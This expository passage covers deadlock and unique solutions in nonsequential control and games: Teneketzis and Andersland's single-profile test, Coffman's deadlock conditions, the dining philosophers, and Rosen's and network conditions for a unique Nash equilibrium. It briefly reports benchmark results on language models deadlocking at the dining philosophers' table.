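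In *Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time* (1989), the economists Leo Simon and Maxwell Stinchcombe treat continuous time as the limit of discrete time. They let agents act only at the points of a grid, find the outcome, and repeat this with finer and finer grids. The policy of acting exactly when one has acted at every earlier moment then has a definite result. The first grid point has no earlier points, so the agent acts there and at every later point, however fine the grid. The limit is to act always, which is one of the infinitely many solutions found above.

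Some policies have no limit as the grid becomes finer. An agent that switches between 0 and 1 at every opportunity switches twice as often when the number of grid points doubles, and the outcomes never converge. Simon and Stinchcombe therefore admit only a class of policies whose outcomes converge to the same limit on any sequence of ever finer grids. Among other conditions, they bound the number of times an agent may change its action.

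In *Trees and Extensive Forms* (2008), Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Klaus Ritzberger restrict the game tree but not the policies. They ask which trees, including infinite ones, guarantee that every combination of policies leads to exactly one outcome. Decision problems in continuous time can have a well-defined tree and still fail this requirement. Roughly, each position in the tree must have a next position along every branch, and a play that has passed through infinitely many positions must also continue at a definite one. Continuous time violates the first condition because no moment has an immediate successor.

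The choice of remedy affects what an equilibrium means. Under the conditions of Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, an agent can compare its policy with every alternative, because each alternative leads to one outcome. In the framework of Simon and Stinchcombe, an agent in equilibrium cannot gain by switching to another admitted policy, but a switch to a policy outside that class may have no defined payoff.

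## Working with systems that can deadlock

Restricting the policies also helps in finite systems. Many real systems lack property CI, the condition that rules out deadlock for every policy profile, because their designers cannot choose who knows what. Teneketzis mentions routing, flow control and concurrency control in computer networks, where some protocols never deadlock and others do. A protocol is a policy profile, so an engineer needs to know whether one particular profile avoids deadlock, even if others deadlock under the same information structure.

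### Testing one profile

Andersland and Teneketzis (1994), in *Information Structures, Causality, and Nonsequential Stochastic Control. II*, identify a property that is necessary and sufficient for a single policy profile to be free of deadlock, and prove that it also ensures the profile has an average payoff. The property concerns the information partitions of the policies in the profile. Each policy's partition puts two configurations in the same cell if the policy prescribes the same action for both. This partition can be coarser than the agent's information field, because an agent may ignore part of what it knows.

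In a finite system, we can test a policy profile for deadlock by letting the agents act one at a time. In each state, we look for an agent whose policy prescribes the same action whatever the remaining agents do. We fix that agent's action and look again among the rest. The profile passes if every agent gets to act in every state. When several agents could act, it doesn't matter which one we choose, because the others will still be able to act later and will take the same actions. Once all the agents have acted, their joint action is the only solution in that state, and the N-pass procedure would find it too.

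Teneketzis illustrates the single-profile condition with a state ω that is 0 or 1 and three agents, where agent i chooses uᵢ to be 0 or 1. Agent 1 sees ω. Agent 2 sees the larger of (1 − ω)(1 − u₁)(1 − u₃) and u₁u₃. Agent 3 sees ωu₂. Agents 2 and 3 copy their signals, and agent 1 either chooses the opposite of its signal or copies it.

| Agent 1's policy | Solutions in state 0 | Solutions in state 1 |
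|---|---|---|
| u₁ = 1 − ω | (1,0,0) | (0,0,0) |
| u₁ = ω | (0,1,0) | (1,0,0) and (1,1,1) |

The system does not deadlock in state 0. Agent 3 sees 0 whatever happens, so agents 1 and 3 can act immediately, and agent 2 then learns whether their actions match. In state 1, agent 2 sees u₁u₃ and agent 3 sees u₂. If agent 1 chooses 0, the product is 0 and agent 2 can act without waiting for agent 3. If agent 1 chooses 1, agents 2 and 3 each see and copy the other's action, so neither can go first.

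In both profiles, agent 1 takes one action in state 0 and the other in state 1, so it uses the same information and its partition has the same two cells. The partitions of agents 2 and 3 are also the same. The profiles differ only in which action agent 1 takes in each cell.

A profile cannot always be certified by removing the information that nobody uses and testing the smaller structure. This works for some profiles of the copying pair. If agent 1 always chooses 1 and agent 2 copies, removing agent 1's view of agent 2 leaves a sequential structure. In the three-agent example nothing can be removed, because all three agents respond to everything they see. Any structure that lets agent 1 play 1 − ω also lets it play ω, which gives two solutions in state 1, so the working profile does not belong to any solvable structure. Andersland and Teneketzis (1992) had already shown in *Information partitions,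 deadlock, and non-sequential stochastic control* that such profiles exist, which is why they studied profiles one at a time.

Most profiles in the example work. Each agent has four policies, which makes 64 profiles. A profile fails only if agent 1 chooses 1 in state 1 and agents 2 and 3 both respond to their signals. Each agent has two policies that meet its part of this condition, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 profiles fail. In state 1, four of these have two solutions and four have none. Because of these eight profiles, the whole structure fails CI.

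Teneketzis suggests that engineers look for the best profile among those that pass the single-profile test. However, agents can no longer choose their policies separately, since whether agent 1 may play ω depends on what agents 2 and 3 do. As a result, a team that improves its profile one agent at a time can get stuck. Suppose the team in the example earns 1 if agent 1 chooses 1 in state 1, and nothing otherwise. At first, agent 1 plays 1 − ω and the others copy, so the team earns nothing. Agent 1 cannot switch to 1 in state 1, because agents 2 and 3 would then deadlock, and a change by agent 2 or agent 3 alone does not affect the payoff. The team would earn 1 in state 1 if agent 2 switched to "always 0" and agent 1 to ω, but no single change that keeps the system running improves the payoff.

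### What a fixed order costs

The simplest way to avoid these problems is to fix the order in which decision makers act in advance and let nobody's information depend on a later action. Andersland and Teneketzis showed that this can reduce a team's payoff.

A network of two detectors shows where such a loss can come from. An event of kind 0 or kind 1 happens near detector 1 or detector 2. The nearby detector registers the kind. The distant one registers only that the event was not near it, but it can receive the nearby detector's report. Each detector sends one bit to a control room, which has to work out the place and the kind from the two bits.

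Suppose the nearby detector always reports the kind. If detector 1 is distant, it repeats detector 2's report. If detector 2 is distant, it sends the opposite of detector 1's report. The last column of the table shows the best the detectors can do if detector 1 must always report first.

| Event | Reports when the nearby detector goes first | Reports when detector 1 always goes first |
|---|---|---|
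| near detector 1, kind 0 | (0,1) | (0,0) |
| near detector 1, kind 1 | (1,0) | (1,0) |
| near detector 2, kind 0 | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| near detector 2, kind 1 | (1,1) | (0,1) |

The four pairs in the middle column are all different from one another, so the control room is always right. Equal bits mean the event was near detector 2, and different bits mean it was near detector 1. The detectors don't need an umpire to tell them whose turn it is, because each can determine on its own whether to report at once or wait.

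If detector 1 always goes first, no policies can produce four different pairs. When the event is near detector 2, detector 1 does not know its kind, so it sends the same bit for both kinds, say 0. Those two events then use up the pairs (0,0) and (0,1), so detector 1 would have to send 1 for both events near itself. But detector 2 knows about those events only from detector 1's bit, so it would send the same bit for both. The same argument applies if detector 2 always goes first. Under any fixed order, then, at least two events produce the same pair, and if all four are equally likely, the control room is right at most three times in four.

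Each detector can be in four situations and sends one of two symbols, so it has 16 policies, and there are 256 profiles. Eight of these profiles identify every event, and in all eight the order of reporting depends on where the event happens. A design with a fixed order could still identify every event if it allowed more communication. If detector 1 reports first and detector 2 can send one of three symbols instead of two, detector 2 can use one symbol for events near detector 1 and the other two to distinguish the kinds of event near itself.

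Most research nevertheless covers only sequential systems. In the 2012 tutorial *Information Structures in Optimal Decentralized Control*, Mahajan, Martins and colleagues restrict themselves to these systems and explain that with nonsequential ones it is much harder even to state a well-posed problem, because one must ensure that it is causal and free of deadlock. In the 2023 version of the paper on imaginary agents, Simpson and Yüksel report that the field as a whole has concentrated on sequential systems, including in work on whether best policies exist and how to approximate and learn them. They add that many practical systems are nonsequential, and that research on them has made only modest progress since the work of Witsenhausen, Andersland and Teneketzis.

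Studying only systems with a fixed order is a reasonable way to divide up the research, because sequential problems with scattered information are already very hard. The restriction is harder to justify as a description of a particular network. The detector example proves only that a fixed order can worsen performance, so anyone who imposes one has to work out how much performance their own system loses.

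### An extra agent who guesses first

A problem can sometimes be made sequential without giving up the flexible order. *Decoupling non-sequential stochastic control problems* (Andersland, 1991) does this by adding one agent, which sees the state and, before anyone else acts, announces a guess at the whole joint action. Each original agent then receives the signal it would have received if the guess were true, and acts on it. The team gets its usual payoff if every action matches the guess, and zero otherwise.

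The payoffs must not be negative, since otherwise the team might prefer a wrong guess. If payoffs are bounded, adding a large enough constant to all of them makes them nonnegative without changing which profile is best.

In the detector network, suppose an event of kind 0 happens near detector 1, and the extra agent announces (0,1). Detector 1 sees kind 0 and reports 0. Detector 2 receives the guessed 0 as though detector 1 had sent it, and reports the opposite, 1. Both reports match the guess, so the team receives the payoff. If the extra agent had announced (1,1), detector 1 would still have reported 0, and the team would have earned nothing.

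The new problem is sequential because the extra agent acts first and the original agents' information depends only on the state and the guess, so they can act in any order or all at once. A guess û passes the check exactly when û = γ(ω, û), which is the closed-loop equation again. Under CI this equation has one solution, so with the best guesses a profile has the same payoff as in the original problem. Andersland proves that if a guessing rule and a profile together come within some margin of the best payoff in the new problem, the profile comes within the same margin in the original one. The proof assumes CI and a mild condition on the action sets, which finite sets and the real line satisfy. He concludes that a large class of nonsequential problems with N actions is no harder than the hardest sequential problems with N + 1.

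If a structure fails CI, the new problem still has an answer, but the answer may be misleading. In the earlier example, the team earns 2 if both agents choose 1 and earns 1 if both choose 0. If both agents copy what they see, the extra agent announces (1,1), both copy it, and the team collects 2. In the original problem, the agents would still be waiting for each other. The extra agent has in effect picked the better of the two solutions, which neither copying agent can do. The reduction therefore does not help with the systems described at the start of this section, in which only some profiles work.

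The comparison with the hardest sequential problems also offers limited reassurance, because those problems are themselves hard to solve. For a single decision maker who remembers everything, the standard method is dynamic programming, which starts from the last decision and works backwards. Teneketzis explains that this method relies on the expected result of an action not depending on earlier policies, once the later policies are fixed and given what the decision maker knows now. This property fails when information is scattered among agents, because an agent's observation may mean different things under different earlier policies. Witsenhausen devised a version of dynamic programming for such sequential problems, but Teneketzis describes it as often computationally forbidding.

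The reduction also makes the search larger. In the detector network, the extra agent chooses one of four guesses for each of four events, so it has 256 possible guessing rules. Combined with the 256 original profiles, these give 65,536 candidates.

Improving one policy at a time does not work here. Suppose that, for a given profile, the closed-loop equation has exactly one solution in every state, and the extra agent always announces that solution. If an original agent changes an action or the extra agent changes its guess, the two no longer match and the payoff in that state drops to zero. Every such profile, however bad, is therefore person-by-person optimal in the new problem, and finding a better one means changing the guesses and the policies together.

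### Sensors, waiting and speed

A profile that passes the test can still deadlock when built, because the test assumes that each signal arrives as soon as the facts determine it. The earlier pair of sensors could deadlock even though their structure satisfies CI, because one sensor waited for an input it did not need. The same can happen to the working profile at the start of this section, in which agent 1 plays 1 − ω and the others copy.

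Suppose agent 2's sensor collects ω, u₁ and u₃ before calculating its signal. In state 1, agent 1 chooses 0, which already makes agent 2's signal 0. But the sensor keeps waiting for u₃ while agent 3 waits for u₂, so the system stops. The profile runs in both states if the sensors have two shortcuts: agent 2's must report 0 as soon as it has ω = 1 and u₁ = 0, and agent 3's must report 0 as soon as it has ω = 0. Agent 2's sensor could also safely report 0 on receiving ω = 1 and u₃ = 0, but this profile never uses that shortcut, because agent 3 acts last in state 1. An engineer who has settled on one profile can therefore build simpler sensors than if every workable profile had to remain available.

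Sensors also affect concurrency, meaning how many agents can work at the same time. In the earlier example, agents 1 and 2 see nothing and agent 3 sees the product u₁u₂. Suppose agents 1 and 3 each need one minute to act and agent 2 needs ten. If agent 1 chooses 0, agent 3 finishes after two minutes with a sensor that reports at the first 0, and after eleven with one that waits for both numbers. If agent 1 chooses 1, the product depends on agent 2, and agent 3 finishes after eleven minutes with either sensor. Neither sensor causes a deadlock, so the choice depends only on whether the time saved justifies the more complicated device.

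No diagram of arrows between agents can describe this example, so a designer who relies on the partial orders that Teneketzis and Andersland criticise may misjudge how much of the work the agents can do in parallel. Teneketzis asks how complex the sensors must be in two extreme cases. In the first, every signal arrives without delay, which gives the most concurrency the information allows. In the second, signals may arrive as late as possible without causing a deadlock.

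### Deadlock in computers

Computer scientists came to deadlock from a more practical direction. In their systems, the agents are tasks (running programs) that wait for resources, such as a file, a printer or a stretch of memory. Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, in *System Deadlocks* (1971), describe a task that controls the disk channel and waits for a second task to finish updating a file, while the second task cannot finish without the disk. They found four conditions at work in every such case:

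1. Tasks claim exclusive use of the resources they need.
2. Tasks keep what they hold while waiting for more.
3. Nobody can take a resource away from a task before the task has finished with it.
4. There is a circle of tasks, each holding something that the next one is requesting.

Their illustration is a city block with traffic moving around it in one direction. Cars fill all four sides, and the car at each corner cannot move until the car ahead does. Each car occupies its space exclusively, keeps it until the next one is free, and cannot be lifted out. Because the streets form a loop, the cars wait on one another in a circle.

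The fourth condition is the cycle of waiting that stops the agents in the intrinsic model. The other three explain why the tasks cannot break the cycle. The agents in the intrinsic model have no way to break it, because each acts once and cannot act before its signal arrives.

Deadlock can be unavoidable before any task has stopped. If one task holds a file and will later need the printer, and another holds the printer and will later need the file, both may run for some time before either makes its second request. They will still deadlock unless one releases what it holds.

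When there is only one resource of each type, a diagram can show whether a deadlock exists at a given moment. The diagram has a point for each resource and an arrow from resource A to resource B if some task holds A while requesting B. Given the first three conditions, there is a deadlock if and only if the arrows form a closed loop. If there are several interchangeable copies of a resource, a loop is still necessary but no longer sufficient. For example, one task may hold a tape drive and request the printer while another holds the printer and requests a tape drive. If a third task is using a second tape drive and needs nothing more, it will eventually finish and free its drive, which breaks the loop.

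For the general case, Coffman and colleagues detect deadlock by imagining the tasks finishing one after another. They find a task whose outstanding request the free resources can meet, suppose that it finishes and returns everything it holds, and repeat. When no further request can be met, any tasks that remain are the deadlocked ones.

| | Task 1 wants | Task 2 wants | Task 3 wants | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
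| First case | 2 more | 1 more | 3 more | task 2 finishes, then task 1, then task 3 |
| Second case | 2 more | 2 more | 3 more | all three are deadlocked |

In the first case, task 2 finishes with the free drive and leaves two drives free. Task 1 can then finish, which leaves three free for task 3. The test for a single policy profile works the same way. Each decision maker who can proceed does so, and any who remain are stuck.

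### Ordering the resources instead of the agents

To prevent deadlock, a designer must ensure that at least one of the four conditions never holds. Exclusive use is often unavoidable, since two tasks cannot safely update the same file at once. Coffman and colleagues describe remedies for the other three, which they credit to Havender.

To prevent deadlock, a task can request everything it needs at the start and wait until all of it is available, but some resources may then sit idle for long periods. Or a task whose request fails can give up what it holds and ask again for the whole set. This is practical only if the system can easily save and restore the resource's state, as it can with a processor. The designer can also number the resources and let tasks request them only in increasing order. Every arrow in the drawing then leads from a lower number to a higher one, so the arrows cannot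 form a loop.

The standard illustration of deadlock is the dining philosophers puzzle, by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and a philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left and wait for the other, nobody ever eats. This cannot happen if the forks are numbered from 1 to 5 and everyone picks up the lower-numbered of their two forks first. The two philosophers next to fork 1 then both start with it, so one of them has to wait without holding a fork, which leaves enough forks for at least one of the others to eat.

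Numbering the forks orders the resources but not the agents. Who eats first still depends on who reaches a fork first, so the system remains nonsequential. The rule also avoids the problem in the three-agent example, where agent 1 could not tell whether its policy was safe without knowing the others' policies. Every philosopher can follow the rule without knowing what the others will do, and any combination of policies that obey it is safe.

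A rule that fixes the order in which resources are acquired prevents deadlock only among the requests it covers. In IBM's operating system OS/360, one component acquired storage, devices and data sets in a fixed order for each step of a job, which prevented certain deadlocks between steps. As Coffman and colleagues note, programs could still end up waiting for each other in a circle when they used the system's separate facilities for queueing requests.

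If tasks declare their maximum needs in advance, the system can avoid deadlock without numbering the resources. The best-known method, the Banker's Algorithm, grants a request only if all the tasks could still finish one after another, even if each asked for its maximum. According to a University of Virginia course text, its author knows of no modern software that uses the algorithm or anything related. Fixed rules such as resource ordering are far more common, and where an operating system cannot rely on them, it usually detects the deadlock, kills a task and restarts it. The more work the killed task had done, the more this recovery wastes. Coffman and colleagues describe an algorithm that assigns each resource a penalty for removal and looks for the set with the lowest penalty to take back.

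Finding safe policies for a particular system can be computationally hard. *Distributed Controller Synthesis for Deadlock Avoidance* considers processes that each control only their own actions and share locks, which only one process can hold at a time. Deciding whether suitable policies exist is NEXPTIME-complete, even if every process must release its locks in the reverse of the order in which it took them. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the system.

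*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests AI systems on the dining philosophers problem. Copies of one language model fill all five seats and choose simultaneously whether to take a fork, release what they hold or wait. Without messages between the philosophers, the five models tested deadlocked in between 25% of runs (GPT-5.2) and 90% (Gemini 2.5 Flash), against 13% for philosophers who acted at random. Identical agents tend to reach for the same side at the same moment. All five models were also run with the philosophers taking turns in a fixed order. Gemini then never deadlocked, but the change did not help every model. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 60% of these runs, largely because it kept waiting until the time limit, which the benchmark also counts as deadlock. Two other changes were tested only on Gemini, the model that had failed most often. It never deadlocked when the prompt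 told even-numbered philosophers to start with the right fork and odd-numbered ones with the left. Three rounds of messages before each move also brought its rate down to zero in twenty runs, whereas one round had left it at 87%.

*Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, scored each run mainly on whether it avoided deadlock, with a smaller bonus for meals. With five philosophers, Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17% of runs and scored 0.83, close to the best model's 0.87, although its philosophers ate no meals in thirty runs.

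## When simultaneous best responses meet at one point

An engineer who tests a protocol for deadlock starts from a given policy profile. Payoffs can supply a profile too. Suppose that, whatever the others do, agent i has exactly one best action, and call it Bᵢ(u). Then Bᵢ is a policy, the one agent i would follow if it could see the others' actions and wanted the highest payoff. The closed-loop equation for this profile is

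u = B(u),

and its solutions are the Nash equilibria of the game in which all the agents choose at once and see nothing of each other's actions.

Deadlock cannot occur in that game because no agent waits for another, but the equation may still have several solutions or none, depending on the payoffs. Conditions for a unique equilibrium therefore restrict the agents' payoffs, unlike property S, which restricts their information. We assume for now that every agent knows the state, because an agent with a private signal would have to choose a policy instead of one action.

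### Linear best responses

Quadratic payoffs produce linear best responses. If agent 1's payoff is u₁(1 + a·u₂) − ½u₁², its best action is u₁ = a·u₂ + 1. For any number of agents, linear rules have the form

u = Ku + Lω.

The entry Kᵢⱼ of the matrix K is the weight that agent i puts on agent j's action. The diagonal of K is zero, because no agent responds to itself. The matrix L turns the state into the part of each action that does not depend on the other agents.

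Rearranging gives (I − K)u = Lω, where I is the identity matrix. This has exactly one solution, whatever the right-hand side, if and only if I − K is invertible, meaning that its determinant is not zero. Take two agents with

u₁ = a·u₂ + 1 and u₂ = b·u₁ + 1.

If the determinant 1 − ab is not zero, the solution is u₁ = (1 + a)/(1 − ab) and u₂ = (1 + b)/(1 − ab).

Invertibility guarantees that a solution exists, but not that the agents have a way to reach it. If b = 0, agent 2 chooses 1 and agent 1 then chooses a + 1, so each agent chooses only once. The dependency graph has an arrow from agent j to agent i if Kᵢⱼ is not zero, and the same method works whenever this graph contains no cycle.

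If there is a cycle, the agents can try repeated replies, which are the passes used under property CI with best responses as the policies. Let e be the list of differences between the agents' current actions and a solution. One round of replies turns e into Ke, and t rounds turn it into Kᵗe. An eigenvalue of K is a number λ such that Kx = λx for some nonzero x, so each round multiplies an error in the direction x by λ. The errors converge to zero from every starting point if and only if the spectral radius ρ(K), the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of K, is less than 1. With two agents, the eigenvalues are √(ab) and −√(ab).

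| a = b | 1 − ab | Solution | Eigenvalues | Repeated replies from (0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | (2,2) | 0.5 and −0.5 | (1,1), (1.5,1.5), (1.75,1.75), … towards (2,2) |
| 2 | −3 | (−1,−1) | 2 and −2 | (1,1), (3,3), (7,7), … without limit |
| 1 | 0 | none | 1 and −1 | (1,1), (2,2), (3,3), … without limit |

When a = b = 2, the equilibrium is unique, but every round of replies doubles the distance from it. When a = b = 1, each agent wants to be one unit above the other, so there is no equilibrium. If agent 2 instead wanted to be one unit below agent 1, the two equations would be identical and have infinitely many solutions.

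If the graph has no cycle, every eigenvalue of K is zero, so repeated replies reach the solution exactly within N rounds. If repeated replies converge, 1 is not an eigenvalue of K, so I − K is invertible and the solution is unique. Neither implication can be reversed. With a = b = 0.5 the replies converge despite the cycle, and with a = b = 2 the solution is unique although the replies diverge.

*Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) describes repeated replies as a very simple case of learning to play an equilibrium. Starting from zero, they build up the solution as a sum,

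u = Lω + K·Lω + K²·Lω + …

The first term contains the actions agents would take if they ignored one another, the second adds the direct effects of those actions, and each later term adds effects that travel through one more agent. For a = b = 0.5, each agent's sum is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2.

### Patterns of links that always work

It's often easier to find out who influences whom than how strongly. An economist may know which firms compete without knowing how much each reacts to the others. So it helps to know which patterns of influence guarantee a unique solution, however strong the influences are.

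**A pattern of links gives exactly one solution for every choice of weights if and only if it contains no cycle.**

If there is no cycle in who responds to whom, some agent responds to nobody. Once we remove that agent, at least one of the remaining agents responds to none of the others left, and so on. The agents can therefore act in a fixed order, each responding only to those before it, and substituting their actions in that order gives one solution whatever the weights.

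If there is a cycle, we can put weight 1 on each of its links and 0 on every other link. Each agent in the cycle then chooses the previous agent's action plus a constant. Following these choices once around the cycle shows that the first agent's action must equal itself plus the sum of the constants. There is no solution if that sum is nonzero, and there are infinitely many if it is zero, because adding the same number to every action in the cycle gives another solution.

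The theorem still holds if every link must have a weight above zero, which rules out deleting links by setting their weights to zero. Let G be the matrix with a 1 for every link and a 0 elsewhere. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, the spectral radius of a matrix without negative entries is an eigenvalue, and deleting entries cannot increase it. Because G contains a cycle, its spectral radius ρ(G) is at least 1. If every link has the weight 1/ρ(G), then 1 is an eigenvalue of K, so I − K is not invertible. For two agents who respond to each other, ρ(G) = 1, which gives the failure at a = b = 1. For four agents who all respond to one another, ρ(G) = 3, so the equations have no unique solution when every weight is ⅓.

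Among linear rules, the only patterns that give a unique solution for all weights are those with an order of acting fixed in advance. Witsenhausen's three agents, who have a unique solution but no first mover, have no linear counterpart, because the influences in their cycle depend on what the agents do, whereas linear weights are constant.

### Replies that shrink differences

Most best responses are not linear. The simplest general condition for a unique equilibrium is that B be a contraction, meaning that there is a number q below 1 such that, for any two joint actions u and v, the distance between B(u) and B(v) is at most q times the distance between u and v. If u and v were both equilibria, then B(u) = u and B(v) = v, so the distance between them would be at most q times itself and therefore zero. An equilibrium exists because, in repeated replies, each change is at most q times the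 one before, so the actions converge to an equilibrium. This is Banach's fixed-point theorem, which assumes that the set of joint actions is closed. After t rounds, the distance to the equilibrium is at most qᵗ/(1 − q) times the size of the first change.

If we measure distance by the largest difference in any one agent's action, B is a contraction if no agent's reply moves by more than some q < 1 when the others each move by at most 1. Whether B passes this test depends on the units. With a = 4 and b = 0.1, agent 1's reply moves by 4 when agent 2 moves by 1, so the test fails. If we count agent 1's action in units of five, the weights become 0.8 and 0.5, and the test succeeds with q = 0.8. For linear rules, suitable units exist exactly when the spectral radius of K, with every weight replaced by its absolute value, is below 1.

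*Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs* (2026) uses a contraction to prove that a game has exactly one equilibrium on any network in which each agent has finitely many neighbours. Even with infinitely many agents, the error bound limits the distance from equilibrium after a given number of rounds.

### Rosen's condition

Contraction rules out games whose equilibrium is unique but hard to reach. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, gave a condition that covers some of them. Let mᵢ(u) be agent i's marginal payoff, the rate at which its payoff rises as it raises its own action. Rosen's condition, diagonal strict concavity, is in its simplest form

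Σ (mᵢ(u) − mᵢ(v))·(uᵢ − vᵢ) < 0 for any two different joint actions u and v,

where the sum runs over the agents. With a single agent, this means that the marginal payoff falls as the action rises. With several, it means that when the actions move from v to u, marginal payoffs tend on balance to move the opposite way.

Suppose u and v were both equilibria, and let each agent choose from an interval. At u, agent i cannot gain by moving towards vᵢ, so mᵢ(u)·(vᵢ − uᵢ) ≤ 0. At v it cannot gain by moving towards uᵢ, so mᵢ(v)·(uᵢ − vᵢ) ≤ 0. Adding the two gives

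(mᵢ(u) − mᵢ(v))·(uᵢ − vᵢ) ≥ 0

for every agent. The sum over agents is then at least zero, which contradicts the condition, so there cannot be two equilibria. If the action sets are closed and bounded and each payoff is concave in the agent's own action, an equilibrium also exists.

In the two-agent example the condition becomes |a + b| < 2. It holds for a = 3 and b = −3, where agent 1 wants to move with agent 2 and agent 2 wants to move opposite to agent 1. The only equilibrium is (0.4, −0.2), but repeated replies move away from it, tripling the distance each round. For a = 4 and b = 0.1, replies converge but the condition fails because a + b is 4.1. Rosen's full condition allows a positive weight on each agent's term in the sum, which leaves the proof unchanged, and a weight of 10 on agent 2 satisfies it here. *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium*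 (Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan, 2016) extends the condition further.

The proof also supports a weaker condition than Rosen's. If there were two equilibria, the product would be at least zero for *every* agent, so a negative product for one agent is enough to guarantee uniqueness. For linear rules, some agent always has a negative product exactly when I − K is a P-matrix, which means that for every subset of agents, the submatrix of their rows and columns has a positive determinant. With two agents, this condition reduces to ab < 1.

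The sign of the determinant matters when the actions are bounded. For a = b = 2 the determinant is −3, and the equations have the single solution (−1,−1). Suppose each agent can only choose an action in the range from −3 to 3, so that a best response outside the range is replaced by the nearest endpoint. At (3,3) both agents would prefer 7 and stay at 3, and at (−3,−3) both would prefer −5 and stay at −3. The game then has three equilibria, these two and (−1,−1). An invertible I − K therefore guarantees a unique equilibrium only when the actions are unbounded.

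*A variational inequality framework for network games* (Parise and Ozdaglar, 2017) shows how these conditions are related. It describes an equilibrium as a joint action from which no permitted change is an improvement when weighted by the agents' marginal payoffs. A slightly stronger version of Rosen's condition implies the one-agent condition, and also implies that an equilibrium exists when the actions have no upper limit. One form of contraction implies the one-agent condition too, but neither contraction nor Rosen's condition implies the other. *Equilibrium and Pricing in Consumer Networks with Nonlinear Utilities* (2026) models consumers whose purchases affect one another, and proves uniqueness once by contraction and once by Rosen's condition. Both proofs require a consumer's own diminishing returns to outweigh the effects of the network, but they measure those effects differently.

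### Agents on a network

When many agents interact through a network, the conditions turn into bounds on a few numbers that describe it. Let gᵢⱼ be 1 if agents i and j are linked and 0 otherwise, let G be the matrix of these links, and let δ > 0 be the strength of the influence. Actions are zero or more. If the agents' efforts are complements, each does more when its neighbours do more:

uᵢ = 1 + δ·Σ gᵢⱼuⱼ.

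A teenager who smokes more because friends smoke is an example. If they are substitutes, each does less:

uᵢ = max(0, 1 − δ·Σ gᵢⱼuⱼ).

An example might be a farmer who runs fewer trials of a new seed because they can learn from their neighbours' trials.

Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, studied games with complements between linked agents. For the rule above, their condition for a unique equilibrium is that δ times the largest eigenvalue of G, written μ, be below 1. In this simple case the condition is also necessary. By the theorem of Perron and Frobenius, μ has an eigenvector v without negative entries. If we multiply each agent's equation by vᵢ and add them all up, with S for the total Σ vᵢuᵢ, we get

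S = Σ vᵢ + δμ·S.

If δμ ≥ 1, the right-hand side is larger than the left, so no equilibrium exists. Each increase in effort sets off larger increases elsewhere, without end. Just below the threshold an equilibrium exists, but small influences add up to large ones. In a network of eleven agents that Ballester and colleagues use, where one agent joins two close-knit groups of five, the threshold for δ is about 0.213. The most active agent does 1.88 times what it would do alone at δ = 0.1, and 9.17 times what it would do alone at δ = 0.2.

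Their game also allows a uniform rivalry, in which each player's effort lowers every player's marginal payoff by the same amount. The condition does not change, because the rivalry subtracts a multiple of (Σ (uᵢ − vᵢ))² from the sum in Rosen's condition, which can only make the sum more negative.

With substitutes, the lowest eigenvalue matters instead. Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, proved that there is one equilibrium if |λ| < 1/δ, where λ is the lowest eigenvalue of G, a negative number. They used a potential function, an idea that Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed in 1996. A function φ of the joint action is a potential if, whenever one agent changes its action, φ changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. A team's common payoff is a potential for the team. In other games with smooth payoffs, a potential exists if and only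 if, for every pair of agents, each one's action affects the other's marginal payoff equally. The substitutes game, with suitable quadratic payoffs, has the potential

φ(u) = Σ uᵢ − ½·Σ uᵢ² − ½δ·Σ gᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ,

where the last sum counts each linked pair twice. Each agent acts as if it were maximising φ. If φ is strictly concave, it has a single peak and no other point where every agent is content, so there is one equilibrium. It is strictly concave exactly when |λ| < 1/δ.

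Two networks with the same number of links show what the lowest eigenvalue, λ, measures. Both have six agents with three neighbours each. In the first, the agents form two sides of three, and each agent is linked to everyone on the other side, which gives λ = −3. The second is a prism, made of two triangles with matching corners linked, and has λ = −2. Let δ = 0.4. In the prism, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 1/(1 + 3δ), about 0.45. The two-sided network has that equilibrium and two others, in which one side chooses 1 and the other chooses 0. Each idle agent has three neighbours choosing 1, and 1 − 3 × 0.4 is negative, so zero is its best response. On a two-sided network, an increase on one side leads the other side to choose less, which leads the first side to choose even more. In the prism, some of an agent's neighbours are linked to each other, so when they respond to an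 increase by choosing less, each one's reduction weakens the other's.

At δ = 0.4, simultaneous replies in the prism do not converge, since the largest eigenvalue is 3 and 3 × 0.4 is more than 1. The lowest eigenvalue is never larger in absolute value than the largest, so Bramoullé and colleagues' condition is weaker than contraction. It is exact for networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours, but not for others. For a star with one centre and three outer agents, it guarantees uniqueness only up to δ ≈ 0.58, although the equilibrium is unique for every δ below 1.

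When there are several equilibria and the agents adjust gradually, the same eigenvalue determines which equilibria survive a small disturbance. Except in borderline cases, an equilibrium is stable if and only if the condition holds for the network of active agents, those whose actions are above zero. *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks* (2026) uses this to work out who can be active when influence is strong. If the lowest eigenvalue is above −1.618, each connected group of active agents must have one of two structures. Either everyone in the group is linked to everyone else, or the group consists of three fully linked clusters in a row, with everyone in the middle cluster also linked to everyone in the other two.

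For networks with one-way influence, Parise and Ozdaglar compare three measures. Let κ₁ be the least rate at which an agent's marginal cost rises with its own action, and κ₂ the greatest rate at which its neighbours' actions can change that marginal cost. Each of their conditions has the form κ₁ > κ₂·w(G), where w(G) is one of the three measures, so a smaller w(G) allows stronger influence.

| Network of four agents | Spectral norm | Largest row sum | Size of lowest eigenvalue |
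|---|---|---|---|
| all linked to all | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| two sides of two | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| one-way links, two influences on each agent | 2.29 | 2 | not used |
| one agent influences the other three | 1.73 | 1 | not used |

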